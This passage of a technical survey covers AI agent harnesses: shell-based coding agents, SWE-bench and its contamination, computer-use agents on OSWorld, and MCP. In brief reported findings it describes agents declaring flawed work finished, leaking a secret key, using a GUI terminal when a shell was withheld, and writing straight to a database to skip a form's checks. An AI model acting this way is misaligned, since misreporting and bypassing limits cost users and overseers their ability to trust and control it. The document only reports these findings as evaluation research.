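    reply = ask_model(messages)
    command = find_command(reply)
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                            capture_output=True, text=True)
    messages += [reply, result.stdout + result.stderr]
```

Every command runs in a new process, so only changes to files carry over to the next one. The history keeps growing and, unlike SWE-agent's, is never shortened. A developer can simply replace `subprocess.run` with `docker exec` to run the same commands in a container instead of on their own machine. This limits what the agent can access without changing the commands it can write.

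The first version solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that human reviewers had checked. It later reached 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. According to the *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the main directory of Python packages, the group once put a lot of emphasis on special interfaces but found, as models became more capable, that "a lot of this is not needed at all to build a useful agent". The group advises users who want the agent to do something specific, such as submitting a change to a project, to "just tell the LM to figure it out" instead of writing a tool.

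The agent in mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, not counting the code that connects it to models and runs the benchmark. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, put the whole package at about 9,000 lines. An earlier description of the project, preserved in a copy on GitHub's *mini-swe-agent* page, recommended the older SWE-agent to users who "need specific tools". The current description calls mini-SWE-agent the default choice and recommends SWE-agent mainly for people who want to experiment with tools.

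Most of the difference between the bare shell's scores of 11% and 74% doesn't come from the interface. The models were about two years apart, and Yang and colleagues ran their ablations on a different subset of tasks. The group asks only whether a much simpler agent could work "nearly as well". Showing that special commands no longer help at all would require testing the same recent model on the same tasks with and without them, and the project's page doesn't include that comparison.

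The scores do show that a bare shell had become enough for models to do well. In February 2026 the benchmark's makers ran current models with bash alone, and the top ten each solved at least 70% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 76.8%. Four days later OpenAI put the best reported score with any harness at 80.9%. Different settings may explain part of the four-point gap, but even the whole gap is much smaller than the gain from SWE-agent's commands in 2024, which raised the score by more than half.

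The weaknesses those commands addressed had probably become less severe. A linter that rejects bad edits is of little use to a model that rarely breaks files, and showing only 100 lines at a time matters less when the context window is large. GPT-4 Turbo's window held 128,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's, released a year later, held a million. These changes fit the group's explanation, but nobody has separated their effects from one another or from those of additional training on shell commands.

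SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models, since it gives them all the same simple harness. SWE-bench describes the setup as "No tools, no special scaffold structure" (a scaffold is another word for a harness). However, version 2 of mini-SWE-agent brought back function calling, so the model now sends its bash command as a structured tool call. The SWE-bench site warns that results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable.

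### A benchmark that wore out

Later research gives reasons to be careful with all of these scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions.

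OpenAI also found that models' training data had included parts of the benchmark. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another problem verbatim. Every model in the test could reproduce details of at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. By April 2026 the top score was 93.9%, and Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, called the benchmark saturated in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

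A fix that passes SWE-bench's tests is not necessarily a good one. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review fixes that had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, write that SWE-bench consists mostly of simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

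The leaked solutions make it harder to compare interfaces. Search commands and a file viewer help an agent find the right place in a large project, but a model that learned the project, or even the fix, in training can go straight to the right file and will do well with almost any interface. The benchmark may therefore understate how much good tools would help with a company's private code, which the model wasn't trained on.

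### What the specialised tools came down to

Many other groups built software repair agents during this period, and most gave them tools of their own. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June 2025) examined five such agents, using records of their runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its analysis of tools covers the three agents in which the model chooses its own actions: SWE-agent, OpenHands and MASAI.

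The tools had different names, but nearly all of them displayed files, changed files or ran bash commands. MASAI had many specialised tools, including one called `list` that replaced the shell's `ls`. OpenHands had fewer and made up for it by using bash more often. The agents used bash most often to run Python files, and next most often to change directories, list their contents and search. None of the agents had a debugger, which lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect it, or a tool for analysing how the parts of a program depend on each other.

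This fits with the success of mini-SWE-agent. If most special tools only repackage what a shell already offers, then removing them does little harm to a capable model's performance. Ceka and colleagues, however, saw the basic tools as a weakness and recommended giving agents richer ones, such as the debuggers that human programmers use. The two views are compatible, because even if a command that duplicates `ls` may be useless, agents can still benefit from tools that do things they would struggle to do with shell commands.

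The study also found a drawback to letting the model choose its own steps: the agents changed more lines. It compared SWE-agent and OpenHands with agents such as Agentless, whose developers fixed the order of work in advance (find the bug, write a fix, test it). On the same tasks, human developers had changed 38 to 39 lines on average and Agentless changed about 22. SWE-agent changed 102 lines with Claude and 246 with GPT-4o, while OpenHands changed 474 with Claude and 331 with GPT-4o. The agents that chose their own steps often left extra files behind.

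They also accepted bad fixes more often. SWE-agent usually wrote a small test to reproduce the bug. In 17% to 26% of the tasks for which it produced a fix, the fix passed its own test but failed the benchmark's. For Agentless the figure was 4% to 5%. But OpenHands scored highest on the hard tasks, at 19%, and SWE-agent could handle larger changes that Agentless tended to miss. The agents differ in their overall design, so these results don't isolate the effect of a shell. They suggest that the freedom a shell gives leads to messier work, but also to solutions that a fixed procedure would not reach.

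### Agents in the terminal

Within a four-month period in 2025, the three largest American model developers each released a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type shell commands. These agents work directly in the user's project folder.

| Product | First release | Tools for files and commands | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | February 24, 2025 | Bash; reading, writing, editing and searching files | Web search and page fetching; planning, to-do list, questions to the user, sub-agents |
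| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | Shell commands; edits in the form of patches | None named in its opening prompt |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | June 25, 2025 | Shell; reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files | Web search and page fetching; memory for facts about the user |

The row for Claude Code shows its tools in December 2025, the other two rows show them at launch.

Claude Code came first, as a limited preview. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced that it could read and edit code, run tests, use command-line tools and upload finished changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Ten months later, the blogger thepete (2025) captured the complete list of its 18 tools in *Claude Code Tools*. Three ran and managed shell commands, six dealt with files, two dealt with the web, and seven organised the work, for example by starting a second agent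 or asking the user a question. None was specifically for GitHub or for git, the program that tracks changes to code, but the agent can use both through existing shell commands.

OpenAI followed with Codex CLI, which Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, called the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019. Because the code was public, people could read the instructions it gave the model. Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, reported on launch day that the instructions told the model it could run commands and apply patches, which are lists of lines to remove and add. They also told it that it was working in a sandbox and that some actions might need the user's approval. Willison found that the sandbox on Apple computers used a little-documented part of the operating system, but saw no sign of a sandbox for other systems. On those, what the agent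 could do apparently depended on which commands the user approved.

Gemini CLI was also open source, and anyone with a Google account could use it free for up to 1,000 requests a day. Mullen and Salva (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, presented it as useful for much more than programming, including research and making videos. Willison had the agent inspect its own code and counted 11 tools, seven of them for files. Google has since moved individual users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, which also runs in the terminal. *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (Google, 2026) set June 18, 2026 as the date Gemini CLI would stop working for those users.

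Unlike mini-SWE-agent, all three companies combined a shell with a separate way to edit files, although the shell can edit files by itself. Editing was also the one special command SWE-agent could not do without in 2024. Epoch AI made the same choice when it rebuilt its test harness in February 2026. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, models get bash and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, because these tools are closely associated with the two leading providers of coding models and have lasted through several generations of models.

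A separate edit tool, like typed calls in general, is also easier to supervise because the harness can show the user the file and the new text before making the change. Google's *Tools API*, part of the Gemini CLI documentation, says that edits often require confirmation, but it calls for both "careful sandboxing and user confirmation" for the shell tool.

### Vercel's d0: from 17 tools to two

By the end of 2025, agents were also using shells for work other than programming. At Vercel, a web hosting company, employees could ask questions about company data in Slack, and an internal agent called d0 answered them by writing SQL database queries. In December 2025, Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* reported that the company had replaced most of d0's specialised tools with a shell and that the agent had become faster and more reliable.

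The old version included tools for searching the data catalog, finding out how tables fit together, planning a query, checking its syntax and formatting the result. Vercel's engineers had added them because they expected the model to get lost in a complicated database or invent table names. They had to readjust the whole setup with each new model. In the new version, the model reads the files that describe the company's data and searches them with ordinary commands such as `grep` and `cat`.

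The code Vercel published for its new agent lists two tools, `ExecuteCommand` and `ExecuteSQL`, although Vercel writes that it stripped the agent down to "a single tool". The old version listed 17 tools, including the SQL tool. In the new version, the shell ran in a sandbox that held copies of the descriptive files, and database queries still went through the SQL tool. The shell gave the agent a more expressive way to read documentation, but nothing in the published code suggests that the agent gained access to more company data.

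The evidence for the improvement is thin. Vercel compared the two versions on five questions:

| | 17 tools | Shell and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The success rate rose from 80% to 100% because the new version solved one more of the five questions. The old version did worst on that question, failing after 724 seconds and 100 steps, while the new version solved it in 141 seconds and 19 steps. The new version was 3.5 times as fast overall, and about 2.6 times as fast on the other four questions if the average times cover all five. The average step counts must leave something out, since one run of 100 steps would by itself bring the average of five runs to at least 20.

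Vercel also changed several things at once. Along with the tools, it removed long instructions to the model and a hand-written system that selected which descriptions the model saw. Perhaps the old tools were badly designed, like SWE-agent's one-at-a-time search, which did worse than having no search command. If so, a smaller set of better tools might have done as well as the shell. The model doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both versions in the published code use Claude Opus 4.5.

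Vercel's engineers credit much of the result to their files, which have consistent names and clear definitions of every measure. They warn that if a company's data is full of old names and undocumented connections, giving the agent a shell will only produce bad queries faster.

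## 2024–2026: controlling browsers and desktops through the screen

Vercel could give its agent a shell because the company kept its documentation in files and its data in a database. Much office work happens in programs that don't offer this kind of access. The accounting program in the invoice example may have a button for sending payment reminders but no equivalent command. Since October 2024, developers have been able to use commercial models that can find such a button in a screenshot and click it.

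### From a screenshot to a click

The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with a mouse or keyboard action. The harness carries it out and takes another screenshot. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) illustrates this loop with a small spreadsheet of office supplies, where the agent has to enter the June total in cell C5. The model reads the three June amounts (130, 52 and 18) from the screenshot and returns a click at pixel (210, 237), where the cell is. Then it types 200, presses Enter and ends the task.

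That click doesn't refer to C5. If a notification appeared just after the screenshot and pushed the sheet down by a row, the same click would select a different cell and the agent would overwrite it. A harness therefore has to give the screen time to settle. The harness in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, pauses for three seconds after every action. A few of the benchmark's tasks deliberately make the problem worse, for example with a pop-up that keeps moving while the agent tries to book something.

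The computer can be any machine on which the harness can take screenshots and click. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, noted on launch day that Anthropic did not supply the machine, whereas OpenAI ran the sandbox for Code Interpreter itself. Developers had to provide the desktop, so they decided what the agent could access, from an empty virtual machine to an accountant's own laptop.

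Many browser agents work from the structure of the page instead of a picture. A browser keeps a list of the elements on a page, with their text and their function, partly so that screen readers can describe the page to blind users. This list is the accessibility tree, and a harness can send it to the model as text. For an invoice page, it might look like this:

```
heading "Invoice 1047"
text "Overdue since 3 March"
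button "Send reminder" [id 12]
```

The model replies with `click(12)`, and the harness finds the button wherever it now is. The model also gets the exact invoice number, so it can't mistake a 7 for a 1. But the method depends on how the website was built. If the developer drew the button as an unlabelled image, the tree may contain nothing useful. Excel for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, an area that a program paints pixel by pixel, so an agent can't read the spreadsheet's cells from the page source, as Artificial Analysis explains.

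An agent can also use both screenshots and an accessibility tree. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), the original OSWorld benchmark gives agents screenshots and, optionally, the tree. Scores from agents that had the tree are weaker evidence of how well a model can work from screenshots alone.

### Computer use, Operator and the first OSWorld

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on October 22, 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Jackson (2024) reports in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* that the company chose to teach Claude general computer skills rather than "making specific tools to help Claude complete individual tasks". Universe and World of Bits were based on the same idea, but Anthropic applied it to a model that already had general knowledge, such as what a spreadsheet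 is.

OSWorld, published in the same year, became the usual test. It has 369 tasks in real desktop software, such as combining PDF files that arrived by email. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual machine, and a script then checks the machine to see whether the agent succeeded. *Claude Controls Computers* reports that people complete about 72% of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% using only screenshots, according to PPC Land, and 22.0% when it could take more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%.

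OpenAI followed on January 23, 2025 with Operator, an agent that carried out tasks on websites. Its model, described in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reinforcement learning on buttons, menus and text fields. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld. It scored higher on browser tasks, with 58.1% on WebArena, which uses simulated websites, and 87% on WebVoyager, which uses real ones such as Amazon and Google Maps, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI shut Operator down on August 31, 2025, after replacing it with ChatGPT agent, according to Wikiwand's *OpenAI Operator*.

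The models took about another year to reach the human baseline. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 72.4% for people, according to FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance*. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% by August 2026, working from the screen alone. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%.

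The OSWorld tasks behind these high scores typically take a person about two minutes and rarely involve more than one or two programs. Passing them shows that a model can find a menu and change a setting, but not that it can handle a longer job, such as an afternoon's work on someone's expenses.

### OSWorld 2.0 and the models of late 2026

*OSWorld 2.0* therefore uses much longer tasks than the original OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent must claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned web portal. It has to follow a guide in a PDF, find the right amounts among messy receipts, check them against email and bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should submit. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, and a second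 model plays the user in case the agent asks.

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The benchmark reports a partial score for the checkpoints an agent passes and a completion rate that counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The human baseline is working time, not a success rate, though two people worked through every task to check that it was solvable.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a partial score of 54.8%, but completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Around the same time, it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. In the longer tasks, the agents forgot conditions they had read earlier, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Clicking errors were rarely the problem. No model in the analysis of task length completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

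Newer models soon raised the partial scores. The table combines the paper's result for Opus 4.8 with later results collected by Steel.dev, a company that runs browsers for AI agents.

| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed | Who ran the test, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's creators |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
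| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | Google, offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, offline tasks only |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The order of the last four rows means little, because three of the results exclude tasks that need the internet and the fourth uses different tasks and grading. The overall rise is more trustworthy, because Snorkel's result for Opus 5 is close to the 70.6% that Anthropic reported for the same model, and both are far above Opus 4.8's score.

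Completion rates are the better guide to whether someone could hand over a task without checking the work. Even Fable 5.1, which was tested on modified tasks, left more than half of them unfinished. If a completed task counts as 100%, its average score on the unfinished ones was about 62%. A person would still have to find the mistakes in an expense claim that was 62% correct.

Both leading companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better vision. Steel.dev's table does not include these models, so the two companies' most recent flagship models with scores there are still GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

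### What the screen adds to a shell

Unlike a shell, the screen lets an agent use software made only for people. The OSWorld 2.0 tasks involve a video editor, a program for writing sheet music, a visa application site and an insurance claim portal. Some of these have a command-line version or an API, but the agent doesn't need one. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, described this as GPT-6 Astra's main practical attraction for businesses, since developers wouldn't have to build an integration for every application.

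When a person signs in to a website, the browser usually stores a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with every later request to identify the user. An agent working in that browser is therefore signed in too and doesn't need a password or key. A shell command that requests the same page normally gets the login form because it doesn't send the cookie.

Using a person's existing browser session saves a lot of setup, but it also removes a chance to limit the agent. When a company connects an agent through an API, it can often issue a key that lets the agent read invoices but not change them. An agent working in an accountant's browser session has all the accountant's permissions, and the website may be unable to distinguish the agent's clicks from the accountant's. A developer can avoid this by giving the agent a fresh browser and its own account with fewer rights, but doing so brings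 back some of the setup.

### Steps, time and money

Artificial Analysis compared working through the screen with direct file access by running the same 52 office tasks both ways. In one version, models edited Excel, Word and PowerPoint files in a browser, working only from screenshots. In the other, they received the files directly and could run code and view images. A program that used no AI then checked the saved files item by item.

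| | Screen | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the top models | about 98% | 2 to 3 points higher |
| Cost per attempt, GPT-6.1 Terra | $0.17 | $0.087 |
| Cost per attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.90 | $0.94 |

On a second set of banking tasks, which were much longer and had a median of ten source files, using code cut the cost by about 80% for GPT-6.1 Terra and about 90% for GPT-6 Luna. The saving probably grows with task length because a script can process a whole folder at once, while an agent using the screen has to open, scroll through and close every file.

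The comparison favours code in one respect, because the test supplied the files. Code isn't an option when a document exists only inside a web application with no download button. The comparison also disadvantages code slightly, because some instructions mention actions in the Office interface, such as cutting text with Ctrl+X, that make little sense in a script.

Clicking accurately no longer accounts for much of the difference in scores. Five of the models that Artificial Analysis tested, including Opus 5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the points the top models lost were on two tasks that required following a drawn line. In the seven models whose errors Artificial Analysis examined closely, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported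 that the work was done and mentioned no problem.

Long tasks are far more expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* puts the average cost per task at about $72 for Opus 4.8 and $26 for GPT-5.5, which completed 13.0% of the tasks. Dividing the cost by the completion rate gives about $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and $196 for GPT-5.5. A person who took 1.6 hours per completed task would have to earn roughly $220 an hour to cost as much as Opus 4.8, and the tasks it completed were probably shorter than average. Prices have been falling since. Simular, which makes computer-use agents and helped build the benchmark, reports $15.70 per task and a 28.25% completion rate for its own agent, according to Steel.dev. That is about $56 per completed task.

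When Claude Opus 4.7 could take only one action per turn, it averaged 318 turns per task, and the three-second pauses alone added up to about 16 minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that its partial score rose with the step limit, from 20.3% at 150 steps to 39.8% at 300 and 49.1% at 500.

Developers have reduced the number of turns by letting the model send several actions at once, such as a click, some text and the Enter key. This lowered the average for Opus 4.8 from 190 turns to 103 and raised its completion rate slightly, from 18.5% to 20.6%. The cost hardly changed, from about $76 to $72. Batching saves waiting time, but the model still has to work out what to do, and it can't check whether one action worked before sending the next.

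The newest models are also quicker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the launch briefing, OpenAI said Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed", as Fortune (2026) reported. Astra's time is less than half the human median, but the 40-minute figure comes from a simulation, and Astra missed more than a quarter of the available points.

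A mistake at the screen can also affect things outside the task. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but included a file containing a secret key. In another, an agent saw that only about 398 MB of disk space remained and still downloaded 372 MB of audio. OpenAI tests for such behaviour internally with computer tasks chosen to provoke it. The rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 11.5%.

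### Agents that use both the screen and code

An agent might do best with both code and the screen, since code is cheaper and the screen reaches more programs. An agent that controls a whole desktop usually has both already, because most desktops include a terminal. The Claude models in *OSWorld 2.0* acted only through Anthropic's computer use tool, yet they could open a terminal and type commands into it. Across the agents analysed in the paper, clicks made up 27.4% of all actions and terminal commands 24.7%. If a company withholds the bash tool but gives an agent mouse and keyboard control, the agent may still be able to use a shell.

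GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and direct file edits, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and another 37% on the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 did well when a task's data had a clear structure, but it tended to miss requirements that appeared only on the screen, such as a warning beside a form. Opus 4.7 handled these requirements more reliably. In this part of the study, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%.

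MiniMax M3 also mixed the two approaches, but it kept switching between them without making progress, and it scored zero on 45% of the tasks. The benchmark's creators suspect that the switching is itself a cause of failure. It may just as well be a symptom, because a weaker model is more likely to get stuck and try another approach. They had only one run per model and warn against treating any of these patterns as causal. A proper test would give the same model the screen alone, code alone, and then both.

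Artificial Analysis came closest to such a test, but it left out the combination. Two other recent benchmarks include it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that mix graphical programs, a command line, code and a browser. Its automated judge checks the agent's files, screenshots and logs as well as the final result. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 professional tasks and lets agents choose among a screen, a shell, code and API calls. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on this benchmark and Claude Opus 5 scored 55.5%. These scores measure how well agents do with all the tools available, so they don't isolate how much the screen contributes.

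Checking the result is harder when an agent can use code. In some OSWorld 2.0 tasks, an agent could earn points by editing a website's stored data directly instead of filling in the site's form. The team looked for such loopholes and tried to close them. For one task, it considered both routes valid because the final state was the same. But a real expense form may also reject a claim without a receipt or notify a manager, and an agent that writes straight to the database skips those steps.

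### Typed tools for websites and phones

Website and app makers can offer typed tools for agents to call instead of clicking through the interface. Google, Microsoft and Apple have worked on ways to do this inside the browser or the operating system.

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that engineers at Google and Microsoft drafted. A page registers functions with the browser, and an agent in that browser can call them. The name refers to the Model Context Protocol, but a WebMCP tool runs inside the open page and needs no separate server. In simplified form, based on the early drafts, the accounting site could offer its reminder button like this:

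```js
navigator.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "send_reminder",
  description: "Send a payment reminder for one overdue invoice.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { invoice: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["invoice"]
  },
  execute: ({ invoice }) => sendReminder(invoice)
});
```

The function uses the accountant's existing login, just as the button does. One call replaces the three turns per customer that the invoice job needed at the screen, and the agent can't misread a number on the screen. The drafts also let a developer turn an ordinary web form into a tool by adding a few attributes. In February 2026, Google released an early preview in Chrome that developers had to switch on themselves. On a website that registers no tools, the agent still has to use screenshots or the page structure.

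Android's version is AppFunctions, which Google introduced with Android 16. An app declares functions such as creating a note or finding a photo, and the operating system lets an authorised assistant discover and run them. In February 2026 Google demonstrated this on Samsung's Galaxy S26, where a user could ask Gemini for pictures of a cat and get them from Samsung's Gallery app. Google also announced a fallback for apps without such functions, in which Gemini would operate the app's ordinary interface. The fallback began as a preview on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, for a selection of food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea.

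Apple's App Intents, the oldest of the three, arrived with iOS 16 in 2022 and was not originally meant for language models. Developers declare an app's actions and their parameters in code, and people can run them through Siri, Shortcuts and Spotlight. In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that would choose and combine these actions itself, but in March 2025 it postponed the release. This Siri was supposed to understand what was on the screen but act through App Intents rather than by tapping buttons. iOS normally prevents one app from operating another, so outside developers couldn't easily add screen control as a general fallback on the iPhone, though they can on a Mac once the user grants permission.

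Falling back on screen control weakens the limits an app maker sets by choosing which functions to offer agents, just as a shell weakens the limits set by a catalog of tools. If a food delivery app offers agents no function for changing the delivery address, an assistant that can operate the app's screen can still change it in the settings, unless the app or the operating system stops it.

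## 2024–2026: the Model Context Protocol and programs that call its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives any service a uniform way to offer typed tools to any agent. It spread quickly, and some agents had so many tools that the definitions alone filled much of the context window. Since late 2025, developers have dealt with this by loading fewer definitions and letting the model write programs that call the tools.

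### From M×N connectors to M+N

Before MCP, connecting an agent to a service usually meant writing a connector for that pair. The ChatGPT plugins of 2023 worked only inside ChatGPT, so a company that also wanted to appear in another assistant had to build another connector. Connecting M agents to N services this way takes M × N connectors. If they all support the same protocol, each agent and service needs only one implementation of it, or M + N in total. For 10 agents and 50 services, that means 60 implementations instead of 500 connectors.

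Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gave the same reason for creating the standard: every new data source required its own custom implementation. But MCP reduces the total number of programs needed only when there are several agents. A company with one agent and 50 services needs 50 connectors without MCP, and 50 servers plus a client with it, so MCP saves the company work only if other people have already written the servers.

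### A tool call over MCP

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the harness that communicates with servers. A local server runs on the user's machine and exchanges text with the client, much as a command-line program does. The client reaches a remote server over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages.

Suppose the accounting company from the invoice example runs a remote server. The user gives the harness the server's address and signs in through a browser, typically with OAuth, a standard by which a program receives a limited, revocable token instead of the user's password. The client then asks which tools are available:

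```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
```

In simplified form, the server replies with its definitions:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "list_invoices",
    "description": "Return all invoices with the given status.",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["paid", "open", "overdue"]}
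      },
      "required": ["status"]
    }
  }],
  "ttlMs": 300000
}}
```

The last field lets the client reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. So far the model has not been involved. The harness now adds the definition to the model's context, and when the model calls the tool, the client passes the call on:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "list_invoices", "arguments": {"status": "overdue"}}}
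```

The server runs its own code and returns the result, which the harness gives to the model:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Invoice 1047, customer 88, 12400, due 3 March"}],
  "isError": false
}}
```

If the call fails because of a bad argument, the server sets `isError` to true and describes the problem. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on these messages, recommends showing such errors to the model so it can try again. A server can also reply with a request for more information, such as the user's confirmation. The client then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer.

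The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It requires servers to check their inputs and control access. A server can change its list of tools, so a deployer who approves a server is also approving tools that someone else can add later. A server may label its own tools, for instance as read-only, but the specification requires clients to treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

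MCP servers can also offer broad tools, such as `execute_sql`, an example from the specification. At launch, Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser.

### Adoption and the current specification

Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created MCP, and Anthropic published it on November 25, 2024. According to press reports cited in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*, rival companies soon decided to adopt it, OpenAI in March 2025 and Google in April 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

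The current specification, the fifth, is dated July 28, 2026. Earlier versions began each connection with a handshake, in which client and server agreed on what they supported, and a remote server could then give the client a session ID. A company running many copies of its server had to send each client back to the same copy or share session records among all the copies. The new version has no handshake or session. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of the server can answer it, according to the project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

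A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. According to the blog, this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the official MCP software kits get more than 400 million downloads a month, a fourfold increase within the year. Automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so the number of people using MCP must be far smaller. Some direct evidence of use comes from Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The company stated in the July announcement that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month.

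### What a large catalog costs

Connecting a server takes little effort, but each of its tools adds a definition to the model's context. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) gives figures for an agent connected to five servers. The last column is calculated from those figures.

| Server | Tools | Tokens for definitions | Tokens per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
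| GitHub | 35 | about 26,000 | about 740 |
| Slack | 11 | about 21,000 | about 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | about 3,000 | about 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | about 3,000 | about 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | about 2,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | about 55,000 | about 950 |

The agent in this example has used 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything, about 170 times as many as the definition of Anthropic's bash tool takes. In one of Anthropic's own setups, tool definitions reached 134,000 tokens. Prompt caching, in which model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, lowers the price of resending definitions but doesn't free any room in the context window.

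A long list of tools also makes mistakes more likely. Anthropic found that the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong parameters, especially when tools had similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

Tool results also take up space in the context window. In another post from November 2025, Anthropic describes an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer record in Salesforce. The model reads the whole transcript when the first tool returns it, then writes it all out again as an argument to the second tool. Anthropic estimates that this adds 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. That is plausible, since two hours of speech at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens, and the transcript passes through the model twice. The model can also make copying errors, and a longer document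 may not fit in the context window.

Anthropic's proposal was to let the agent read only the definitions it needs and move the data with a program. By its account, this reduces the tokens used from 150,000 to 2,000:

$$1 - \frac{2{,}000}{150{,}000} \approx 0.987$$

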